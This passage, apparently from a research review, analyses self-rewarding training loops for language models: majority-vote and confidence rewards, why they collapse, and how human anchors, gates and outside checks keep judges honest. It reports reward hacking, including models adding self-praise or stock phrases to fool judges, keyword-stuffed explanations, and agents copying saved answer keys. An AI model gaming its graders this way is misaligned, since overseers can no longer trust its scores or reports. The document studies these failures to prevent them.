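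A fixed judge can therefore go stale because it was too weak to begin with, and a stronger fixed judge may last longer. When no stronger judge is available, updating the current one is the better choice, as long as something other than its own verdicts corrects it. DynamicRubric uses ranked answers for this, and J-Zero uses pairs ordered by how the system made them. The majority vote used neither, and it left the judge less accurate on the hard rules at the end of training than at the start.

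## Agreement and confidence as the reward

A program can also score a model's answers without relying on the model to judge them. It can count how often the model gives the same answer, or look up how much probability the model assigned to what it wrote. Both scores take little compute, but they are useful rewards only if the model tends to be right when it is consistent or confident.

### Self-Rewarded Training

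Shafayat and colleagues call their version of majority-vote reward Self-Rewarded Training. The model, usually Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to each question, and the solutions that reach the most common answer earn the reward. The updated model then writes the solutions for the next vote.

At first, self-training worked about as well as training on true answers, measured on held-out competition problems. The votes also improved as the model learned, which made the training feedback better. On MATH-12K, a set of easier problems, both methods produced similar gains. On past AIME questions, self-training did as well or better over ten passes through the data.

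On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question. After 1,200 steps, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote the word "espionage" and then answered 1 instead of 8. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH-12K.

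The collapse follows from the reward formula. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model answers a question with $a$. With enough votes, the majority answer is the likeliest one, so the average reward on that question is

$$\max_a p(a).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer to the question, right or wrong. A model that memorised the answer key would earn 1 on every question, and so would a model that answered "1" every time.

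The usual KL penalty breaks this tie, but only by a small margin. Suppose the starting model gives the majority answer 60 per cent of the time and the answer "1" 1 per cent of the time. Switching entirely to the majority answer adds $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51, to the divergence, while switching entirely to "1" adds $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.6. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the penalty for the second switch is only about 0.004 larger than for the first, while the reward for full agreement is 1.

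The problem is worse on hard questions. If 90 per cent of attempts already agree, more agreement can add only 0.1 to the reward, but if 20 per cent agree, it can add 0.8. Most of the remaining reward is therefore in questions where the vote is split and least reliable. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on such questions it is easier for the model to become consistent than to learn the mathematics. When they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up for three passes and came close to that of training with true answers on the full set. They could also identify the easy questions without an answer key, by the size of the majority.

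### A convergence theorem for confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give a much more optimistic account of self-training. They analyse a model that scores each response $y$ by the log-probability it assigns to it,

$$r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y),$$

which is a different reward from the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used. In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of responses, and a step similar to DPO makes the new model favour the ones that the old model considered likelier.

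The theorem relies on a *condition number* $\kappa$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. It equals 1 for a completely confident model and grows as confidence falls. If the most likely response to a prompt has 100 words and each word has probability 0.9, that prompt contributes about 38,000 to the average. Fu and colleagues show that in the worst case, a single round is unreliable unless $n$ is much larger than $\kappa_0$, the initial condition number.

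After $T$ rounds, let $y_T^*$ be the final model's most likely response to a prompt. The share of prompts on which the model gives this response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, leaving out constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The starting condition number appears only in the second term of the numerator, and that term decays exponentially. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $c = 0.01$, it shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 each round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the rounds overcomes a poor start.

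The definitions undercut much of that conclusion. Because $c$ covers every round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term therefore starts no larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound, however many there are. A starting model with low confidence still weakens the guarantee through $c$, which doesn't decay.

A more basic limitation is how the theorem measures success. It uses the probability of the model's own favourite response and makes no reference to a correct answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", yet they also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases. A small example shows that the process can amplify them.

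### Squaring the odds

If each round fully optimises the reward, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the new model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With an update strength of $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two responses. Suppose a question has only two possible responses, and the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.60. The odds in favor of the wrong response start at 1.5 to 1 and rise to 2.25, about 5.1, and about 25.6 over the next three rounds.

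| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The condition number improves in every round while accuracy falls from 40 to 4 per cent. The theorem assumes a smaller $\beta$, which speeds this up. With $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong answer reaches 0.99 in one round.

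If the right answer had started at 0.60, it would have risen to 0.96 by the same steps, and the last column would be identical. Over many questions, accuracy moves towards the share on which the starting model's most likely answer is right, so the process helps when that answer is right more often than a typical attempt. If every question starts with a 60–40 split and the most likely answer is right on 70 per cent of them, average accuracy rises from 54 per cent towards 70. If it is right on only 40 per cent, accuracy falls from 48 per cent towards 40.

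The log-probability reward can also favor a wrong answer where a majority vote would not, because it scores whole responses, and many differently worded solutions can reach the same answer. Suppose the right answer has a total probability of 0.60, spread evenly over six wordings, and the wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 in a single wording. A majority vote would usually pick the right answer. Squaring each response's probability gives the right answer a total weight of $6 \times 0.01 = 0.06$ and the wrong one a weight of 0.16, so after one round the right answer's probability falls to about 0.27.

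Confidence also depends on length and repetition. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards and tuned the settings separately for each.

| Reward | What scores well | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions of the next word that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
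| Probability | A high product of the word probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per word | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetition |

If each word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer has a joint probability of 0.35 and a twenty-word answer has 0.12, so rewarding joint probability favors short answers. Averaging over words removes this bias, but the model can then raise its average by padding the answer with predictable text. Fu and colleagues assume that all responses have the same length, so their analysis cannot show the bias toward short answers.

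He et al. also combined the most stable settings they had found for majority voting and kept training. Accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

### From one question to thousands

He et al. also prove a convergence theorem for majority voting. If the majority answer to a question never changes and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. A full round of optimisation multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a probability of 0.60 would move to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97 over three rounds, although real training completes only part of each round.

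The theorem alone cannot explain the collapse. A model that settled on its first majority answer to every question would end up as accurate as its first votes, which are usually more accurate than its single attempts. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, many majority answers must change from right to wrong. He and colleagues present tests in support of the assumption that majority answers stay the same, but that assumption can't hold through such a collapse.

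The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses one set of weights for all of them. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues first trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained it separately on six problems where the highest reward usually went to a wrong solution, and its answers to two test problems it hadn't trained on became correct. Raising the model's confidence on one question can therefore change its answer to another. That helped here, but on DAPO the tendency to answer 1 probably also spread through the shared weights.

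Small question sets seem to limit this kind of spread. In 600-step runs, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. KL divergence reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He and colleagues suggest that the model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their training on the 30 AIME 2024 questions, where the model settled on a single response to almost every question and remained accurate.

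Even training on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong improved the model's results on AIME 2024 and AMC, another American competition. The model can't have learned those skills from correct answers. It may have become more decisive on problems where it already leaned towards the right answer. Better formatting may also explain the gain, since He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from such rewards to formatting.

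Freezing the votes prevents the collapse more directly. Shafayat and colleagues stored the untrained model's majority answers and trained against them. Training was stable and performed about as well as Self-Rewarded Training. Some of the stored votes are wrong, but they stay fixed during training, so a model that starts to answer 1 to everything loses reward.

Some models can train on live votes for much longer than others. He and colleagues recorded the training step at which fewer than 1 per cent of rewards were accurate, and across seven models it ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues recommend this measure as a way to choose a model with little compute, and say that it needs no answer key. However, they define reward accuracy by comparison with true rewards, which do require an answer key.

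### The gap between generating and verifying

Majority voting can teach a model something because picking the best of several answers is often easier than producing a good one. Shafayat and colleagues express this as a difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the selected answer} - \text{accuracy of a single attempt}.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 per cent of attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10 per cent. A vote over 32 attempts will almost always be right, which makes it nearly 60 percentage points more accurate than a single attempt. Training on the vote makes single attempts more accurate, which narrows this gap. Once every attempt gives the same answer, the vote is no more accurate than one attempt, and the model can't learn anything more from it.

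Results from repeated self-training fit this account. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports three rounds with Gemma 3 4B on logic puzzles. The share of single attempts that were correct rose from 31.0 to 44.1 per cent, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent. The model had become more likely to give correct answers it could already find. Similarly, when Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on a test set's own questions, a vote among its answers was only slightly better than the same vote before training.

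A vote also misses correct answers that are in the minority. In slides on the RESTRAIN method, Yu points out that at least one of 64 attempts is right much more often than the majority is. *RESTRAIN* (Yu et al., 2026) penalises overconfident answers and avoids relying entirely on the vote. It reports a relative gain of up to 140.7 per cent on AIME 2025, with results close to those of training on true answers.

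Another option is to have the model read the competing answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups solutions by their final answer, summarises one solution from each group, and asks the model to choose the most plausible. These choices were right substantially more often than the majority vote. An answer that only a few attempts reached can win if the model can tell that its reasoning is better.

He et al. tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic, so it is easier than searching for one that works. The model wrote expressions and judged whether they were correct, and its judgments served as the reward. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model exploited its own checking errors, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Self-verification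 clearly outperformed an entropy reward.

The base model learned with only one of two checking prompts. An instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. He et al. group self-verification with external rewards such as running code, but this overstates how external it is, because the checker changes with the model and depends on the wording of a prompt.

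### RLER and the self-confirming loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, examine which errors in a vote do the most damage. They compare each reward with the one that the true answer would have given, and measure three things:

- **Noise** is the average size of the error.
- **Coupling** is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used and the reward that the model's own votes would give. It equals 1 when the model alone sets its rewards.
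- **Skew** compares two kinds of error, rewards withheld from right answers and rewards given to wrong ones. It is the ratio of the first to the second, minus the ratio expected if errors struck right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose there are ten attempts at each of two questions. On the first question, nine attempts are right, so the vote makes no errors. On the second, six attempts share a mistake, three are right and one has a different wrong answer. The vote rewards the six attempts that share a mistake and withholds rewards from the three right ones, so the noise over both questions is 9/20, or 0.45. The ratio of withheld to undeserved rewards is 3/6, or 0.5. Across both questions, twelve attempts are right and eight are wrong, so evenly spread errors would give a ratio of 1.5. The skew is $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, and the negative sign indicates too many undeserved rewards.

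To separate the effects, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic arithmetic problems and added controlled errors to the true rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from correct ones.

They then ran ordinary majority-vote training and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards. With no corrections, final accuracy was 57.6 per cent. Correcting 10, 30, 50 and 100 per cent of the undeserved rewards raised it to 66.6, 75.4, 83.1 and 96.0 per cent respectively. Correcting all the wrongly withheld rewards instead raised it only to 74.8 per cent.

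The 96.0 is surprisingly high, since true answers gave 93.2 in the main comparison on these problems. This is probably because, when the vote is wrong and every undeserved reward is removed, all attempts at the question score 0 and the question stops affecting training. A voting method that gave no answer whenever the vote was wrong would be nearly as useful as an answer key.

Their method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), is meant to come closer to this without the answer key. It trains two or more copies of a model on different questions and pools their votes, so that no copy sets its own rewards alone. The reward also depends on the copies' combined confidence, $\alpha$, which ranges from 0 to 1. For an answer with a share $q$ of the pooled votes, the reward is $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha$ if it is the leading answer and $(1-\alpha)q$ otherwise. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and two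 answers have shares of 0.5 and 0.3, they get 0.75 and 0.15, where a plain vote would give them 1 and 0. RLER then drops some attempts from training. When confidence is low, it keeps fewer of the attempts that gave the leading answer. Finally, it merges the copies into one model.

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, averaged over six mathematics tests. Of the methods compared with RLER, Co-rewarding scored highest. *Co-Rewarding* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that this method sometimes matches or beats training on true answers.

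| Training | Single attempts that are right (per cent) | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER closed most of the accuracy gap between training with majority votes and training with true answers. But with every method that didn't use true answers, the model could solve fewer problems in eight attempts after training than before, though the drop was smaller with RLER.

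The arithmetic problems are a stricter test because Tan and colleagues generated them to rule out the model having already seen the test questions. A four-copy version of RLER reached 71.5 per cent on these problems, compared with 60.4 for the best rival and 93.2 for true answers. Most of RLER's gain came from pooling the votes, which raised accuracy from 57.4 to 67.6. The blended reward raised it to 69.6, and dropping attempts raised it to 71.5.

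Dropping attempts separated right votes from wrong ones less well than Tan and colleagues suggest. RLER kept an average of 12.0 of 16 attempts when the pooled vote was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. When the vote was wrong, the share of wrong rewards fell from 65.5 to 50.5 per cent.

The copies also start from the same model and may share its mistakes. During training on DAPO, the pooled vote's lead over the average copy grew to 4.9 percentage points, then shrank to 2.1 by the end. If both copies confidently make the same mistake, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the mistake earns almost the full reward. Correcting it requires information from outside the votes, such as a small share of true answers.

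## What keeps a standard tied to human intent

A loop needs information from outside when its own records can't show whether it has kept to its goal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a bibliography entry, which can look the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a checker who reads only the citing paper can't tell. They generalise this into a small theorem. If two possible runs leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can classify both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

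The theorem is nearly true by definition, but it applies only to some loops. When a majority vote gets a maths problem wrong, the record still includes the problem, which determines the answer, so a better solver could find the mistake without any outside information. When a model writes short stories and grades them, the record would look the same if its readers preferred a different kind of story. The model can guess their taste from its training, but only people can confirm the guess.

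People can build their intent into a loop in at least five ways. Some anchors work in more than one of these ways. Running a program, for example, can filter problems as well as check answers.

| How the anchor acts | Example | Intent it can carry | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits what the loop can produce or keep | The outer walls of a maze | Where to search | Which of the permitted outputs is best |
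| Supplies a fixed part of the score | A program that tests one feature of an answer | Requirements that someone can write down | Everything the program doesn't test |
| Mixes human examples into training | Solved problems, ranked answers | Preferences that people can show but not define | Outputs unlike the examples |
| Verifies results from outside | Re-running an agent on known cases | Correctness, as far as the cases cover it | Whether the task was worth doing |
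| Limits how fast the judge may change | One judge update for every ten generator updates | Only what the judge had learned already | The direction in which the judge moves |

### Limits on what a loop can produce

Novelty search failed when the maze's outer walls were removed, though its scoring rule hadn't changed. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found something similar in a language model that sets its own problems. The model writes a short Python program, then tries to predict what it will print. A gate admits a program to the training pool only if it runs twice with the same output.

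Before training, the model predicted about 14 per cent of outputs correctly. The next table shows this percentage after training. The ranges cover different ways of rewarding the model for writing programs.

| Reward for predictions | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the program's real output | 71 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Matching the model's other attempts | 67 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

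Without the gate, the agreement reward led to the usual collapse onto a shared answer. The reward for real outputs also failed, but because the model began to write programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed, which left no single right answer to learn. In a small artificial language where every valid expression has exactly one value, models trained without the gate stayed near their starting accuracy when rewarded for true answers, but still got worse when rewarded for agreement.

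Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed programs through, using the agreement reward. At 5 per cent, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, though test accuracy hardly moved. Raising the share from 20 to 40 per cent cut test accuracy from 65.1 to 0.4 per cent. These thresholds are rough. When they trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced the 5 per cent leak, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for the strict gate throughout. It would be odd if a late leak did more harm than an early one, so individual runs probably vary a good deal.

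Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the DAPO problems all have definite answers, yet majority-vote training on them still collapsed. Pu and colleagues also trained for at most 700 steps, and late in the strict run fewer than 1 per cent of the model's proposals entered the pool. The gate also reflects very little human intent. It excludes programs without a fixed output, but a program that only prints the number 1 would pass.

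### A fixed part of the score

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a language model to imitate the environments that software agents work in. For example, it predicts what a terminal would display after a given command. A second language model scored each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The first model learned to include self-praise in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the simulation more faithful.

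Some training tasks came with a program that returned right or wrong. The team scaled this result to 0 or 25, where 25 was also the judge's top score, and combined the judge and the program in a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are weights in a sum, failing the program's check lowers the score by 2.5 points, and self-praise would have to add about 2.8 points to the judge's score to offset that. But praise on a line that the program doesn't check carries no penalty. The team therefore added two other remedies. It required the judge to use exact matching for content with only one correct form, and it gave the judge only the prediction, without the reasoning around it. The paper doesn't test the three remedies separately, so it is unclear whether giving the program a tenth of the score would have been enough without the others.

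The team also tried rewards that relied more directly on real environments. In one, the judge decided whether a prediction or an earlier model's attempt was closer to the real output, and learning was slow. In another, the judge had to tell predictions from real output, and training barely progressed. When a prediction was almost identical to the real output, either verdict was arbitrary, so a reward can work poorly even when its anchor contains exactly the right information.

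### Human examples in the training mix

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, measured how few true answers are needed to stop a collapse. In their method, RLME, a judge is given a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "yes". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths problems and used the model's current weights as the judge. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost exactly as it did when they trained with true answers.

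With further training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions increasingly contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the generator learned to use phrases that got favorable verdicts from most of the judges.

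Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the correct answers to a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10 per cent and declined only slightly when it was 1 per cent. The generator could not distinguish these problems from the others, so it could not use its tricks only on the problems where the judge lacked the answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why such small shares can matter. Suppose a stock phrase raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 when the judge doesn't have the answer, which adds 0.095 to the reward. The model also becomes less careful and starts making mistakes, so when the judge does have the answer, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.05 and the reward drops by 2.99. If the judge has answers for 10 per cent of problems, the habit adds 0.09 to the average reward and subtracts 0.30, so training discourages it. If the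 judge has answers for only 1 per cent, the habit adds 0.09 and subtracts 0.03, so training would encourage it unless the judge gave wrong answers a probability far below 0.05.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't constrain how it reasons. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts showed models the right answer along with each problem during training, then replaced it with a random answer in the test. Models rewarded for correct answers had learned to argue for whatever answer they were given. A model rewarded for solutions that led logically from the question to an answer mostly ignored the random answer and was right over 80 per cent of the time.

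In R-Few, Yu and colleagues use human examples to guide the questions as well as the answers. The challenger is given between zero and five human-written questions before it generates a new one, and the solver is trained on a mix of human and generated questions. The human questions come from a 1 or 5 per cent sample of a collection of 232,000. In R-Zero, which has no human examples, a measure of the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later rose only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer questions contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. R-Few's questions became harder too, but their length and variety stayed steady.

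Average scores on nine benchmarks rose too.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 per cent | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 per cent | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE (documents, no human questions) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| The full human collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples may explain only part of R-Few's results. R-Few also gave the challenger a warm-up and filtered the solver's questions for difficulty, and removing either one lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points. No experiment removed only the human examples. SPICE's results also suggest that a large supply of documents can have much the same effect as human examples.

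### Comparing generated videos with real ones

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a video generator whose reward model scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal format. This saves computation but makes the reward easy to exploit. With the reward model frozen, its average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a benchmark score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28. The generator had started producing outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model gave all of them high scores.

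Training the reward model on the generator's latest videos wasn't enough to prevent drift. The generator was still trained to reach a fixed high score. Its videos improved at first but then became nearly motionless, and its motion score fell below 20. Its scores for consistency between frames rose, because a still picture is perfectly consistent.

CORE continues to train the reward model but changes the generator's target. The main reward term encourages a higher score only until the generated video matches a real video for the same prompt. A second term rewards the generator for bringing the generated video's internal features closer to those of the real one. CORE also trains the reward model to rank better real videos above worse ones, because otherwise it could do well just by detecting artificial footage. The motion scores the paper reports for step 600 range from 82 to 87.

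According to Su and colleagues, the two learning versions differ only in the generator's objective, so it matters where in the loop the real videos are used. The gain was mostly in stability, as CORE averaged 84.1 on six quality measures and the other version reached 83.6 at its best. The evidence for stability also covers a fairly short stretch of training, since the unanchored run with the same learning rate still scored 82.7 at step 400 and had collapsed by step 750.

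Real examples can pass on features that nobody meant to reward. The generator copied the camera movements of the real videos, and its still scenes lost image quality, probably because the training videos were low-resolution.

### How small the human share can become

Seed data in self-rewarding models shapes the start of the loop, whereas the examples in RLME, R-Few and CORE keep returning. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes this kind of repeated correction with a simple model. Let $P$ be a fixed reference distribution, such as human text, and let $Q_t$ be the distribution that the model produces in round $t$. If a share $\alpha_t$ of each update comes from the reference, then

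$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t,$$

and every round multiplies the remaining difference from $P$ by $1-\alpha_t$. A constant share of 1 per cent halves the difference in 69 rounds. As in Turgeman and Tirer's analysis of model collapse, the share can even shrink towards zero. If it falls like $1/(t+1)$, starting from one half, only 1 per cent of the difference remains after 99 rounds. If it falls like $1/(t+1)^2$, about half of the difference remains for ever.

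This model is too optimistic for a loop that scores itself, because nothing in the model makes the difference grow. In the earlier illustration of a judge that favors length, the corrective force $k$ had to exceed $aB - sG$, and a share that shrinks towards zero eventually falls below any such threshold. According to the paper, experiments and formal checks can also correct a system without being part of its training data.

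### Verification from outside

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrite an AI agent's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts. One model diagnoses the agent's failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third approves or rejects it. Before the third model sees a draft, ordinary code checks it, for example by confirming that the new instructions still produce output in the right format. After a change goes in, the program tests the agent again and reverses the change if the agent passes fewer training cases. A rejection by the code is final, even if the third model approves the change.

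Over about fifty rounds, these fixed checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of those had passed the code's first checks and were approved by the model, but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. However, part of the verification still depends on a language model, which judges whether a case passes when the task has free-form answers.

Verification also fails if the agent can reach the answers. In early runs, agents found results from previous tests saved on their computer and copied the expected answers. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts, while the same agent scored 68.1 per cent without access to the files. Wahi noticed the copying because the answer key for one of the 47 cases wrongly listed a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would report.

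Outside checks cost time and money, so people have to decide how often to make them. Li and colleagues divide a long task into units, and assume that each is correct with probability at least $p$ if all the earlier ones were. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at or above a target $\tau$, a stretch can contain at most

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

units. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, that is 13 units. With $p = 0.99$, it is 68. In a loop that retrains itself, a value of $p$ measured in the first rounds may be too high for later ones, which would make the recommended gaps too long.

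### Slowing the judge down

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, May 2026) describes an experiment in a world small enough to examine completely. Each output is a string of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed quality that the judge can't see. The generator and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts out partly able to rank outputs by quality.

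The program can list every output, so it calculates the generator's average quality and the judge's alignment exactly. Alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives averages at the end of training.

| Condition | Quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, judge updated with the generator | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
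| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated a tenth as often | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Slower updates plus correction on a small labelled set | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| 10 per cent true labels throughout | 2.21 | 0.99 |

In the baseline, quality improved once and then stayed almost flat. By the third round, the generator produced nearly the same output every time, and the judge's ratings of that output kept rising. Averaging several judges helped mainly by avoiding one especially bad run.

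Sarr treats the last row as an upper limit, not a practical method, because it gives the judge direct access to true quality during training. The result shows that the world itself didn't cause the baseline's plateau. The correction in the row above also uses true labels, but on a held-out 5 per cent set, and Sarr found that it helped mainly when the judge was already changing slowly.

The slower judge ended up less aligned than the frozen one, yet its generator did clearly better, which is harder to explain. Alignment is measured over all 4,096 outputs, but the generator produces only a few of them, so the overall figure may not reflect how the judge did on the comparisons that mattered. The difference may also be partly luck, since Sarr ran the baseline five times and reports the best of several settings for each remedy.

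An experiment like this can show that language, human bias and a large model aren't needed for scores to rise while quality stalls. Sampling error can't explain the result either, because every output is counted. But the experiment can't be used to work out how often to update a real judge, and its remedy would be difficult to copy. Sarr draws the correction set evenly from all possible outputs, which works with 4,096 strings but not with text, because almost every random string of words is gibberish.

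CORE updates its reward model ten times for every generator update, the opposite of what Sarr recommends. The two results are compatible if the content of the updates matters more than their frequency. Each of CORE's updates includes a comparison between real videos, so frequent updates bring the reward model back towards a fixed standard. Sarr's baseline judge learns from the generator's outputs without any such correction, so frequent updates only make it drift faster. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a generator that adapt closely to each other without outside grounding can end up relying on the same shortcuts.

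Conservative settings alone may not keep a standard tied to human intent. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) updated a model and its reward together on 311 programming problems, using the most conservative of three settings. Results on similar problems improved for a while, but the model also moved away from its starting point, and the gains did not carry over to a second benchmark.

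### Anchors that are wrong, narrow or outgrown

An optimiser can satisfy the wording of a fixed standard without serving its purpose. In one of Wahi's loops, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The human explanations were a real anchor, but the judge measured similarity of wording.

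Human labels can also cover too few cases. Wahi tuned another judge, which rated software quality, on 15 projects that senior engineers had scored. It gave the same score as the engineers on 80 per cent of those ratings, but exact agreement was 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 projects. A model calibrated on the engineers' scores had labelled the other 39, so some of the gap may come from that model's mistakes. Repeatedly rewriting the judge's instructions did not improve agreement on the full set. The only change that helped was making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent with the scoring guide unchanged.

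Some anchors are wrong. A program that imported reviewers' decisions marked contracts as compliant whenever a particular phrase was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. When the agent correctly reported that one of these contracts lacked required tax clauses, the system counted the report as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Tying the system more closely to those labels would have done more damage.

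How much error a loop can tolerate depends on whether it also chooses its own problems. Pu and colleagues cite work by Plesner and others in which, on a fixed set of problems, a checker with up to 15 per cent wrong labels gave almost the same results as a perfect one. In Pu and colleagues' own experiments, bad problems changed what the model proposed next, so errors could lead to further errors.

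A good anchor can also become outdated as the generator improves, a problem that *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* addresses. The frozen reward model in the video experiments became unreliable within a few hundred updates. New human examples are the obvious remedy, but they are cheap to collect only where people can produce them quickly and agree on them.

### Checkable answers and matters of taste

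For tasks such as checking a proof, Li and colleagues suggest that people can do most of their work in advance by writing the specification and testing the checker. The main risk is then that the specification doesn't match what people wanted. Tasks such as setting a research agenda or a policy goal have no agreed specification yet, and for these Li and colleagues would leave the decision to people and use AI for analysis and advice.

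This difference helps explain why 1 per cent of true answers had such a large effect in RLME. The answer to an arithmetic problem stays the same whoever checks it, and a few known answers are enough to penalise a bad habit that appears across thousands of problems. A judgement that one story is better than another is a much weaker check, because other readers may disagree and it may not apply to a style that the generator develops later. No experiment described here tested whether such a small share of human judgements is enough for questions of taste.

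Systems for open-ended tasks often check facts against a source and rely on a model to judge the rest. In *SCOPE* (2026), one model writes tasks based on documents and another answers them. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the source document, writes a list of grading criteria for each task, and scores the answers. This copy can check an answer's facts against the document, but the document usually can't establish whether the answer shows good judgment or is pleasant to read, so the starting model's preferences set the standard for those qualities.

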